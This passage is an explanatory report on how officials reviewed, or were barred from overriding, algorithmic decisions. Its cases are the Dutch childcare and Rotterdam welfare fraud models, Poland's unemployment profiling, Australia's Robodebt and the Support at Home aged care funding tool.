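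Another rule, an automatic threshold that requires no machine learning, helped decide who counted as dishonest. Amnesty International, drawing on that inquiry, reports that parents with a fraud label who had to repay more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Parents with this second label could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford. It was applied in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases the model had selected, or about 12%.

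Other parents came under suspicion through group investigations. From 2013, a joint team known as CAF looked for people who organised benefit fraud, often by investigating childcare agencies, and Toeslagen could then check the parents who used those agencies. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that these investigations had not used the model. It corrected this on 21 April 2022 in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), which said that a screening team had added risk scores to its assessments and could share them with CAF investigators. The tax authority had told the data protection regulator about this use before the regulator's 2020 report.

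Officials also searched directly by nationality, which needed only database queries and spreadsheets. From July 2013, they had a standing request for monthly data on the nationality of all applicants, so that staff could spot a rise in claims from one group. According to Amnesty, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also found that using nationality in these fraud investigations was unlawful and discriminatory.

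The 2024 study offers the most direct way to separate the model's effect from these other causes. Dienst Toeslagen compared the 600 childcare files with 600 others that the office had selected by a simple rule, that the claim exceeded a certain yearly amount. Each set included 100 files chosen because the parent was a recognised victim of the scandal. Among the remaining 500 in each set, the government had recognised 146 parents as victims in the model's group and 145 in the rule-based group. Caseworkers were even less likely to send reminders in the rule-based group, where they sent 14 for 197 missing or incomplete replies, compared with 71 for 221 in the model's group.

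The checks therefore seem to have been about equally harsh however a file was selected. But the agency was examining its own conduct, it sampled files by outcome, and it did not ask whether any individual decision was right. Even if the checks were equally harsh, some parents faced them partly because they were single, poor or foreign.

The main investigations emphasised different problems. Amnesty concentrated on the model and called its use racial profiling, though it said explicitly that it did not attribute all the harm to the model. The data protection authority examined only the use of personal data. It found discrimination by nationality, but accepted the manual check as enough to keep the model outside the EU's rules on solely automated decisions. The 2020 inquiry focused mainly on strict laws and their enforcement.

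A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, came closer to Amnesty's account. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, the inquiry found that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. Amnesty's description of the selection is largely consistent with the official record. But the model alone does not explain why a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a small error.

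### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Outsiders could not test the childcare model. The ministry told parliament it could not hand over the software and released more than seventy documents instead. Toeslagen had no records of how it had trained the model before March 2016.

Journalists got much further with a similar system in Rotterdam, which had used a machine-learning model since 2017 to look for fraud among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the source code through a freedom of information request and the trained model after months of negotiation. The city refused to release the training data, but it had accidentally left it in the code of a file of charts it sent the journalists.

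The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It ran each person's data through 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. The city referred people in the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 a year on average.

Because the journalists had the model, they could alter one fact about a person and see how the score changed. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the results. Being female raised the score, as did being young or a parent.

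An investigator could have learned very little from the score, because it ranked a person against other recipients without identifying a payment, address or date to check. The city had trained the model on past investigations, and its "fraud" label covered accidental as well as deliberate breaches, so even a high score was not a prediction of dishonesty.

The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If random checks found a breach in 10 cases out of 100, for example, about 15 of the 100 people the model selected would have a breach, and the other 85 would be investigated unnecessarily.

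Some of these investigations involved only bank statements and proof of address. In others, investigators visited people's homes, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The journalists' tests could have shown those investigators which characteristics had raised a score, but not whether the person they were visiting had broken a rule.

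## Why did Polish job centre staff rarely change the computer's classification?

From 2014 to 2019, every job centre in Poland used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups. Staff interviewed each person and typed in most of the answers that the computer scored, so they knew much more about the person than the Dutch caseworkers, who did not know why the model had sent them a file. Polish staff also saw the result and had the final say on it. They changed fewer than 4% of the results, although many were critical of the system.

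The system added up points and used no machine learning. A caseworker who knew the rules could have done the sum on paper, but the labour ministry kept them secret.

### What depended on the profile

Poland had more than two million registered unemployed people in 2012, and its job centres could do little for most of them. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that in 2011 fewer than 13% got active help, such as training or subsidised work. Only 17% received unemployment benefit. Registration gave everyone free health insurance, and job centres complained that this attracted people who could not work or did not want to. The law gave priority to groups such as the long-term unemployed, but about 90% of the unemployed belonged to at least one such group, so in practice staff chose whom to help.

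The ministry wanted those choices to be more uniform. It could not give orders to the job centres, which belonged to local government, but it could propose new laws and it controlled the software that all of them used. The 2014 reform made use of both. It created three "profiles of assistance":

- Profile I was for people who supposedly needed little help. They got job offers, and other support if the office thought it justified.
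- Profile II carried the widest choice of help, including training, apprenticeships and grants to start a business. People who refused to cooperate could lose their registration.
- Profile III was for people who supposedly had the poorest prospects. It excluded them from all the regular programmes. The law allowed for special programmes and outsourced services instead, but few job centres offered any.

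Profile III's one advantage was that people in it kept their health insurance without having to look for work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* that the profile cut off roughly 300,000 to 400,000 people a year from most help.

### How 24 answers became a profile

The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software used existing records to fill in eight of them, including the person's age, sex, education and time out of work. The caseworker filled in the other 16 during the interview by choosing from preset answers. Each answer, or combination of answers, carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points were supposed to mean that the person was harder to employ.

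The points went into two totals. One, called "distance from the labour market" (*D*), covered obstacles such as age, poor education or a long journey to work. The other, "readiness" (*R*), was about the person's motivation to take a job. The software multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients and compared the result with two cut-offs. In outline, it calculated

*aD* + *bR*

and assigned the profile according to where the result fell. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the last step more simply, as a single total with a maximum of 155. Up to 22 points meant profile I, 23 to 59 meant profile II, and anything higher meant profile III.

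A hypothetical woman of 55 left school early, speaks no foreign language and has been out of work for over two years. On the published scores, she gets 1 point for being a woman, 5 for her age, 8 for her education, 7 for languages and 6 for the time without work. Her total of 27 rules out profile I before she has answered any questions.

In the interview she gets 5 points for living in a remote village. She registered mainly for health insurance (4) and would not have come if she had other insurance (4). She thinks the job centre should find her work (7) and cannot tell when she could start (8). She now has 55 points. Suppose all her remaining answers score zero except the one about whether she would take a minimum-wage job. She replies that there is no bus. If the caseworker records this as "under certain conditions", she gets 1 more point and stays in profile II. If it is recorded as a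 preference for remaining out of work, she gets 7 more and drops into profile III.

The questionnaire also narrowed the law, as her answer about health insurance shows. The ministry's regulation listed "reasons" for registering among fifteen factors to consider, without specifying their weights. The questionnaire asked for one main reason. If a woman needed both a job and insurance, the caseworker had to choose one, and choosing insurance made her look less employable.

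One question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. The possible answers included working without a contract, though the Polish labour code requires a written one. The ministry's handbook for staff treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude.

### Cut-offs chosen to fill quotas

The statute required each person's profile to suit their needs, but the ministry had decided in advance what share of people should be in each profile. An internal report quoted by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur set targets of 20% for profile I, 60% for profile II and 20% for profile III, for "practical, economic and strategic" reasons. In 2013 the ministry tested the questionnaire in 24 job centres, on almost 6,000 people according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020). A statistician then adjusted the formula until it divided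 the people in the trial in roughly the target proportions.

A caseworker who knew all this could have told a man in profile III that his score was above the upper cut-off, and that the ministry had set the cut-off so that about a fifth of people would score above it. That would have explained the result, but not what help he needed.

The points did not forecast his chances of finding work either. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd*, a statistical study of the formula, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the designers had changed the points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers on a scale rise and fall together. Alpha is useful in a psychological test, but it does not show whether the answers predict employment. The formula could produce odd results, such as counting 7 points against a person for speaking no foreign language but only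 2 for being out of work for one to two years.

In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% and adjusted the formula again, without telling parliament or the public. It expected the changes to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Someone who gave the same answers before and after the changes could therefore have received different profiles.

The actual shares missed both targets:

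| Profile | First target | Second target | Actual share, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20% | 15% | about 2% |
| II | 60% | 70% | 63–68% |
| III | 20% | 15% | 29–35% |

The designers had set the cut-offs using earlier data, and the people staff assessed later evidently scored higher. About twice as many people as the ministry had planned ended up in the group that received almost no help.

### The price of disagreeing

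Caseworkers could accept the computer's result without explanation, but they had to type a justification into the system to change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) that the software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes of profile. The ministry could inspect these changes. If caseworkers had also had to justify agreeing with the computer, they would have had less to gain by accepting a result they doubted.

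Caseworkers had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each caseworker. According to the ministry's figures for December of that year, an average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the caseworker's 16 questions. A justification that took three minutes to write would have lengthened that interview by more than half. In 2015 most interviews lasted four minutes or less.

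AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, also says that staff feared how their supervisors would react if someone later questioned a decision. A caseworker who accepted a bad result could blame the computer, but an override was the caseworker's own decision and was recorded in writing.

The ministry's handbook encouraged caseworkers to change a profile if a claimant's answers and attitude did not seem to match. The ministry was worried that people would lie to get help, so it presented the caseworker partly as a check on the claimant. The handbook did not similarly encourage caseworkers to change a profile because they thought the points themselves were unfair.

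### What the override figures count

The lowest published figure for how often staff changed the classification is 0.58%. One footnote in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's 2020 article attributes it to the "first years" of profiling, but another refers to the first six months. The 2021 study confirms that it covers the first half-year, in 2014. About half of the caseworkers never changed a result in those months. The figure of under 4% comes from later research, so overrides probably became more common over time. In November 2014 the ministry added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage them.

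Both percentages are shares of all classifications, so they don't measure how many wrong results the staff caught. Nobody could have calculated that, because the ministry never established what a correct profile was. It did not properly test whether the score measured employability. Instead it took the small number of overrides as a sign that the tool was working, so even doubtful results that caseworkers approved to save time counted as evidence for it. The ministry did this even though it acknowledged in its own reports that staff avoided overriding the tool.

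A survey suggests that staff rarely doubted the computer's results. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one caseworker in each of 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong. 18% said they always changed it, 40% usually did, 9% did so about half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% never changed it. If these answers are accurate and the caseworkers had similar numbers of cases, staff changed somewhat more than half of the results they doubted. Since they changed fewer than 4% of all results, they would have doubted at most about 7%.

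The rate of changes seems very low, given that 80% of job centres wanted the system changed and 44% found it useless in their daily work, according to an official evaluation reported by AlgorithmWatch. Some caseworkers may have exaggerated their independence in the survey, but staff could also prevent a result they disliked from appearing on the screen in the first place.

### Changing the answers instead

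Caseworkers sometimes chose answers to get the profile they wanted. Secret scoring made this harder but still possible, because the handbook explained which attitudes the questionnaire was meant to detect. In other cases they had to improvise because no answer fitted. In the 2019 survey, 61% said this happened in at least half of their interviews.

The question about obstacles to finding work offered more than twenty answers, but they did not include homelessness, a criminal record or "other". The 2018 study by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describes how caseworkers handled homeless clients. One chose "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it seemed to be hygiene. Some asked further questions until they found a listed difficulty, such as poor health. Others decided that the person belonged in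 profile III and made sure they ended up there, whatever the score.

The override rate doesn't count cases in which a caseworker steers the result by choosing the answers. If a caseworker openly overrides one result in 100 interviews and steers ten others this way, the system records one correction and 99 acceptances, although the caseworker has shaped eleven outcomes. A rate of under 4% therefore doesn't prove that the computer decided the rest.

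This steering should not count as meaningful review, because it left no reasons that a supervisor or a court could examine. Unemployed people could not object either, because the ministry told caseworkers to hide the list of answers, and people did not see what the caseworker had ticked. Some did not know that they had a profile. Steering may have helped a person who would otherwise have lost access to training, but it could also put a homeless man in profile III because a caseworker had decided in a few minutes that he was beyond help.

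### Explanations other than automation bias

Automation bias may have been one reason staff accepted the computer's results, but research on the Polish system points to many others. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who criticised the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They found that this reluctance depended on policy and office conditions, and that there were also hidden workarounds.

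Their later study, *How context matters* (2025), combines qualitative and quantitative evidence on the same system. Earlier research had mostly explained deference to machines by the limits of human thinking. This study adds four groups of factors that shape what front-line staff can do, relating to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The other research on Polish job centres offers examples of each.

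The policy was ambiguous from the start. The ministry described the result as advice, but it had introduced the system to make decisions more consistent across the country, and each override made them less consistent. The technology made it easier to accept the result than to change it, and hid the formula. Caseworkers also asked the questions differently. Some read them out word for word, while others reworded them or skipped those whose answers they thought they knew.

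The importance of organisation shows up in the early statistics. In the first half-year, 32% of job centres did not change a single result. Suppose that every result in the country had the same 0.58% chance of an override, independently of the others. An office that profiled 1,000 people would then have a chance of only

(1 − 0.0058)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

of making no changes at all. Unless nearly all of those offices handled very few people, something about the offices themselves must have mattered. AlgorithmWatch describes local cultures that varied a lot, with the computer as the final judge in many areas and just one part of the assessment in others.

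None of this research shows how much each factor contributed. A trial in which some offices had longer interviews, and others did not have to justify overrides, would have helped to separate their effects. The evidence still rules out excessive trust in the computer as the whole explanation, because many staff did not trust it but went along with its classifications anyway.

### Getting the formula into the open

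The ministry refused to publish the questionnaire or the scoring, arguing that unemployed people would adjust their answers if they knew the rules. In 2014 the online magazine *Dziennik Internautów* published a leaked copy of the questionnaire and the handbook. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation, formally requested the algorithm in the summer of 2015 and sued when the ministry refused. On 5 April 2016 an administrative court in Warsaw ruled in the foundation's favour, on the grounds that the formula affected the distribution of public services and was therefore public information.

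Panoptykon then published the questions and the scores. The ministry's worry was partly justified, since AlgorithmWatch reports that the disclosure helped unemployed people understand the system and, in some cases, game it. But the secrecy had also kept the formula from people who might have noticed its faults. Even scholars were confused about what it was. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point to a 2020 article by Kuziemski and Misuraca that mistook this simple set of rules for AI.

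After publication, it was possible to explain how the points added up to a profile, but not how they related to the person's needs, because the designers had never established that link.

### No appeal, and a narrow ruling

The law gave people no way to appeal against their profile, and anyone who refused to take part in profiling lost their status as unemployed. The ministry's regulation of May 2014, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego*, allowed a job centre to set a new profile if a person's situation changed while they were following their action plan. This could help someone who had just recovered from an illness, but not someone whose caseworker had originally ticked the wrong answer. Some people complained through the general rules of administrative law, and a few disputes reached the courts.

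The Human Rights Commissioner, a public ombudsman, did not object to profiling itself. In a reply to the labour minister, *Do MPiPS ws. ochrony danych osobowych podczas profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnych*, Commissioner Irena Lipowicz praised the aims of the reform and concentrated on data protection. The office later applied to the Constitutional Tribunal, criticising the lack of an appeal. According to the notice *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, its main complaint was that the law allowed personal data to be used without proper safeguards.

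The Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) decided the case, K 53/16, unanimously in 2018. It found the rules unconstitutional because the minister's regulation listed the personal data to be used for profiling, while the constitution required that list to be in a statute passed by parliament. The judges also noted that the questionnaire expanded on the factors in the regulation and so changed them. They objected to this mainly because a questionnaire is not a source of law. The ruling did not depend on whether the points were fair or whether caseworkers reviewed the results.

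Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling system ineffective and discriminatory, and said that the lack of support for people in profile III helped to keep them unemployed. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be in that group.

The government chose to abolish profiling, and job centres stopped using it in 2019. It could have complied with the tribunal's ruling by moving the list of data into a statute while keeping the formula, the override rule and the lack of an appeal.

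## What could officials change in Australia's debt recovery and aged care systems?

Two Australian systems have given officials even less power than the Polish caseworkers, who could overrule the computer but seldom did. In the debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, a computer calculated most of the debts and nobody checked them before the letters went out. In the home care system that began in November 2025, a trained assessor talks to every applicant and an official signs every decision, but neither may change the level of funding that an algorithm has set. Neither system needed machine learning, and Robodebt's calculations were simple arithmetic.

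### How averaging created false debts

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits agency, as they went along. Their employers reported wages to the tax office, usually as one total for the year. If the tax office's figure was higher than Centrelink's, the person might not have reported all their earnings to Centrelink.

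That was a reasonable ground for asking questions. But the benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which a yearly total can't show. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by spreading the total evenly over the period of employment the employer had reported, often the whole year.

Suppose, with rules a little simpler than the real ones, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight. The first $100 of earnings doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents until nothing is left at $1,100. For fortnightly earnings *y* between $100 and $1,100, the benefit is

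500 − 0.5 × (*y* − 100)

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker named Tom Reid earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year and claims no benefits. He then loses his job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. He reports this correctly and receives $500 in benefits each fortnight, or $6,500 in total, so he owes nothing. But the tax office has his income for the year as $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

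| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $50 |

Reid therefore seems to have received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and the computer calculates a debt of $5,850, or 90% of the benefit he received.

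Averaging gives the right yearly benefit if someone claims all year and earns between $100 and $1,100 every fortnight, even if their earnings vary, because each extra dollar costs them 50 cents in benefits whenever they earn it. It creates false debts when it moves wages out of fortnights in which those wages could not reduce the benefit, because the person wasn't claiming or had already earned too much to receive anything. The error can also favour the recipient. Someone whose earnings alternate between $0 and $200 is entitled to an average of $475 a fortnight, but would get the full $500 if their earnings were averaged to $100. The method was least reliable for people with casual or seasonal work, who often need benefits for only part of the year.

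### Who had to prove what

Centrelink had matched its records with tax data long before Robodebt. In the older process, a compliance officer looked into each mismatch that the agency chose to pursue. The officer could ask the person for payslips and could legally require an employer or bank to provide records. The agency handled about 20,000 cases a year this way. The automated version, which it introduced in 2016, sent up to 20,000 letters in a week.

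The letter asked recipients to go online and check the yearly total. If they entered their actual earnings for each fortnight, the computer used those. If they did not answer, or confirmed the yearly total, it averaged that total across the fortnights. Reid might well have confirmed his total, since he had in fact earned $26,000. Officials usually became involved only if someone contacted the agency, and the early letters did not give the phone number of the team handling these debts.

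Social security law required the government to establish that a debt existed before collecting it. Robodebt instead made people disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old and from businesses that had since closed. The agency had the power to get records from employers but had largely stopped using it, leaving people without that power to find the records themselves. Reid would have needed something from the warehouse showing the date he left.

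So human review was mostly absent from Robodebt, rather than nominal. No official approved Reid's $5,850. The scheme is good evidence of what can happen when an agency removes its reviewers, but weak evidence of what a powerless reviewer adds. In later versions, staff handled more of the cases, though they still used averaging when payslips were missing. Some of them saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 to explain how the process was producing wrong debts.

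The scheme raised about 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Some of those people had under-reported their earnings and owed money, but averaging could not show which ones. The government later had to refund hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review decisions on their merits, and the process worked as it should for those who got that far. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. He sent the cases back to Centrelink to find out what each person had actually earned.

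A ruling at the tribunal's first level settled only the case in question, and the tribunal did not publish it. When the government lost, it could have appealed to the higher level, whose decisions were public, but it accepted these defeats and went on averaging other people's income. If people had appealed one debt in a hundred and won every time, the government would have lost about 7,900 debts and kept about 786,000.

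The matter became public through a lawsuit by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards a debt calculated by averaging her income. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the debt was invalid because averaged income could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. Earlier that month the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation.

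The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two of its recommendations covered automated decisions in general. One was that people should have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation, and that agencies should make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The other was that the government should set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Investigators later assessed the aged care system against both recommendations.

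### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

Support at Home, Australia's main home care programme, pays for help such as nursing, cleaning and personal care. It began in November 2025 with eight levels of ongoing funding, from about $11,000 to about $78,000 a year. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* records that about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

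The assessor works for an organisation contracted by the government. During a visit or phone call, the assessor fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a long digital questionnaire that includes 11 established clinical tests, such as a depression scale and a mobility index. Assessors use only the tests that seem relevant. The algorithm then calculates a funding level from the answers in three layers. Officials described these layers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law.

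The first layer covers what the person can and cannot do. The second covers how well their needs are already met, so a man who cannot shower alone might get a different result depending on whether his daughter lives with him. The third adds "compounding factors", complications that make someone harder to support than others with similar abilities and help. This layer uses regression equations, which multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. The audit office calls the whole system a rules-based algorithm. The department says it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, but the weights stay the same for everyone until the department updates them.

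One algorithm determines how much care a person gets, and another puts them in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for the money. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) describes a woman whose father had a low priority ranking before he died.

The assessment delegate, an official with the legal power to decide, acts last. The delegate approves the person's access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decides the funding level under section 78. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) has one chapter on delegates' responsibilities and another on their decisions in practice.

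### Why the delegate may not choose another level

The released papers show that assessors and delegates have little discretion over the level of home support. On 14 October 2025 a senior official circulated points on overrides, explaining that delegates make the decision but section 78 requires them to follow the criteria and methods in the Aged Care Rules. On 31 October, the day before the programme began, the department published a new edition of its manual and phoned the assessment organisations. According to the talking points for those calls, if an assessor plans to recommend ongoing home support, the algorithm's outcome "must be accepted by the assessor", because rule 81-10 sets fixed criteria for each level and allows no others.

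The software still has an override function. Assessors may use it to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4, a difference of roughly $8,000 a year when the programme began. Assessors who use the function must enter a reason. The department told organisations that it would monitor overrides from the first day and use contract management to raise any that broke the guidance, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. It also prepared an answer stating that assessors could not override the outcome for First Nations people.

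According to HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, the department had told many assessors that they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, then removed that ability without consultation or announcement. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. The department's talking points describe the change as a clarification that follows "clear legal guidance". The department withheld several pages of the emails as legally privileged, so outsiders cannot judge that guidance.

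Polish caseworkers had the legal power to change a result, and only their working conditions discouraged them from using it. An Australian delegate has no authority to change the funding level, even with ample time and a supervisor's support. Because a legal rule makes this review nominal, better training or more staff would not fix it.

It also differs from Robodebt, although critics often compare the two. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked in parliament on 9 February 2026 whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, has also made the comparison. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes both systems as part of a longer series of attempts to hand difficult judgements to a computer,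 and includes the national disability scheme, which is moving towards computer-guided budgets. The systems are alike for the people affected, who face a figure that the official in front of them will not change. But Robodebt's formula contradicted the law on what people owed, whereas the aged care criteria are part of the law, so it is hard to say what a wrong result would be. If the answers are accurate and the software has no faults, the person has received the level the Rules prescribe, even if every clinician involved thinks it is too low.

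### What assessors can still affect

Assessors decide what goes into the tool by choosing which clinical tests to use and how to record what they see. The department insists that their clinical judgement matters at this stage. If someone finds a mistake, the delegate must ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision.

The department thinks bad results often have a human cause. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objects that the department forbids assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then blames them for those mistakes. Ryan said the department had "missed the point". The department's position is not quite a contradiction, because a person who controls the answers can cause a bad result without having the power to correct it. But this puts assessors in a hard position, because they may not know which answer caused the bad result.

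Some of the assessment answers are probably unreliable. An official, Greg Pugh, told a Senate committee that about 24% of assessments took place over the phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* An assessor on the phone cannot watch someone get out of a chair or see that the fridge is empty. An algorithm treats two people alike only if their assessors have described them alike, so the department's case for consistency depends partly on the assessments, which are the least consistent stage of the process.

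Assessors might also steer results, as happened in Polish job centres. An assessor who thinks a woman needs level 4, but is not allowed to say so openly, has a reason to describe her as frailer than she is. No published evidence shows that this happens in Australia. If it does, the department's monitoring of overrides will not detect it.

### Open to inspection, but not open

In an email of 19 October 2025, an official discussed the Robodebt commission's recommendation that experts should be able to examine government algorithms. The official thought this would be possible for the aged care tool because "it is not a black box model", but acknowledged that the Rules set out only the tool's first two layers. The Rules omitted the regression equations in the third layer, and the department had followed the same practice with its system for classifying people in residential care.

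A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. Both descriptions can be accurate. The official meant that an expert who had the equations could follow them, and the Ombudsman was concerned with people who did not have them. The system is more secret than complex. Someone reading the Rules could tell an applicant how her abilities and existing help had counted, but not what her compounding factors had added or whether one more would have moved her up a level.

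### The department's defence

Officials defend the ban on overrides mainly on grounds of fairness. Aged care money is limited, and the department argues that a standard method shares it consistently among people with similar needs. This argument has merit. If the budget is fixed, an assessor who raises one client's level is spending money that someone else is waiting for. Moving 100 people from level 3 to level 4 would cost about $800,000 a year, which would pay for about 36 other people at level 3. Each assessor sees only their own clients, and generous assessors would draw money towards the areas where they work.

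But this is a reason to limit overrides or have a second person approve them, not to ban them. The argument also depends on people the algorithm treats as alike having similar needs. The department prepared an answer to the question of whether the calculation takes hardship or other extenuating circumstances into account, but the answer describes the three layers again and does not mention hardship.

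The department cites its trial and its experience since as evidence that the algorithm works. The trial ran for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has released the review. The reviewers mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification system operating alongside funding assessments, and did not examine the modelling. They considered it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. They said that the possibility of a human still making the final funding decision was an important consideration in their opinion. Their scope did not include whether the system could work without a human making that decision.

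Taylor Fry also found that assessors rarely used some of the clinical tests. Fewer than 3% of participants (under 660 people) took each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale, probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. This left little data for working out how much weight incontinence or depression should carry. Assessors also seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

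The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which involved an earlier version of the algorithm and informed changes to it. The Aged Care Guide, an Australian information service, reports that officials told a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. This is consistent with the department's account, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and supplied data for building an algorithm. Nobody tried the finished version on real applicants before it began to set their funding. If assessors could override the earlier version and the department kept a record, those overrides would be worth publishing, since they would show how often clinicians disagreed with the results and whether they usually wanted to give more or less.

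Each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that these errors compound when the tool combines the results. The size of this effect is uncertain, because assessors do not use all the tests on everyone and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The article's stronger objection is that no studies have measured how well such integrated assessments predict the services people later use or what happens to them.

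### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The findings came out on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

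The Ombudsman and the department agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they consider an outcome clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

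The Ombudsman also found that the available information did not show the public how an assessor's answers produced a result, and that the department had not complied with either of the Robodebt commission's recommendations on automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the findings appeared. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but could not yet tell whether it would let an independent expert recalculate someone's result. That is a good test of the published information, because an expert who can reproduce results can also find out which answers change them, as the journalists did in Rotterdam.

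The Ombudsman's report supports the claim that nobody can correct a bad result when a decision is made, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received wrong ones. The Ombudsman discounted the department's evidence that the results were correct, because the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

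Individual cases can't settle that either. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr described a person with motor neurone disease, which gets steadily worse, who asked for more support. When the assessor entered the data, the tool recommended less. There is no obvious clinical reason for this, but a wrongly recorded answer could just as easily have caused it as a badly chosen weight. An official free to override the tool could have done so without knowing which was the cause.

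### Requests for review

People who disagree with their funding level, or their registered supporters, can ask the department in writing to reconsider it within 28 days of receiving the decision. The Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

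Reviewers reached a decision in only 224 of the 541 cases, and changed the result in 132 of those, or 59%. As with the Dutch parents who objected, the people who persisted may have had unusually strong cases, so this does not mean that 59% of all results are wrong. The 215 withdrawals are harder to interpret. Some people may have given up or died, and others may have withdrawn because they got a new assessment. Some of the requests without standing may have come from relatives who had not registered as supporters.

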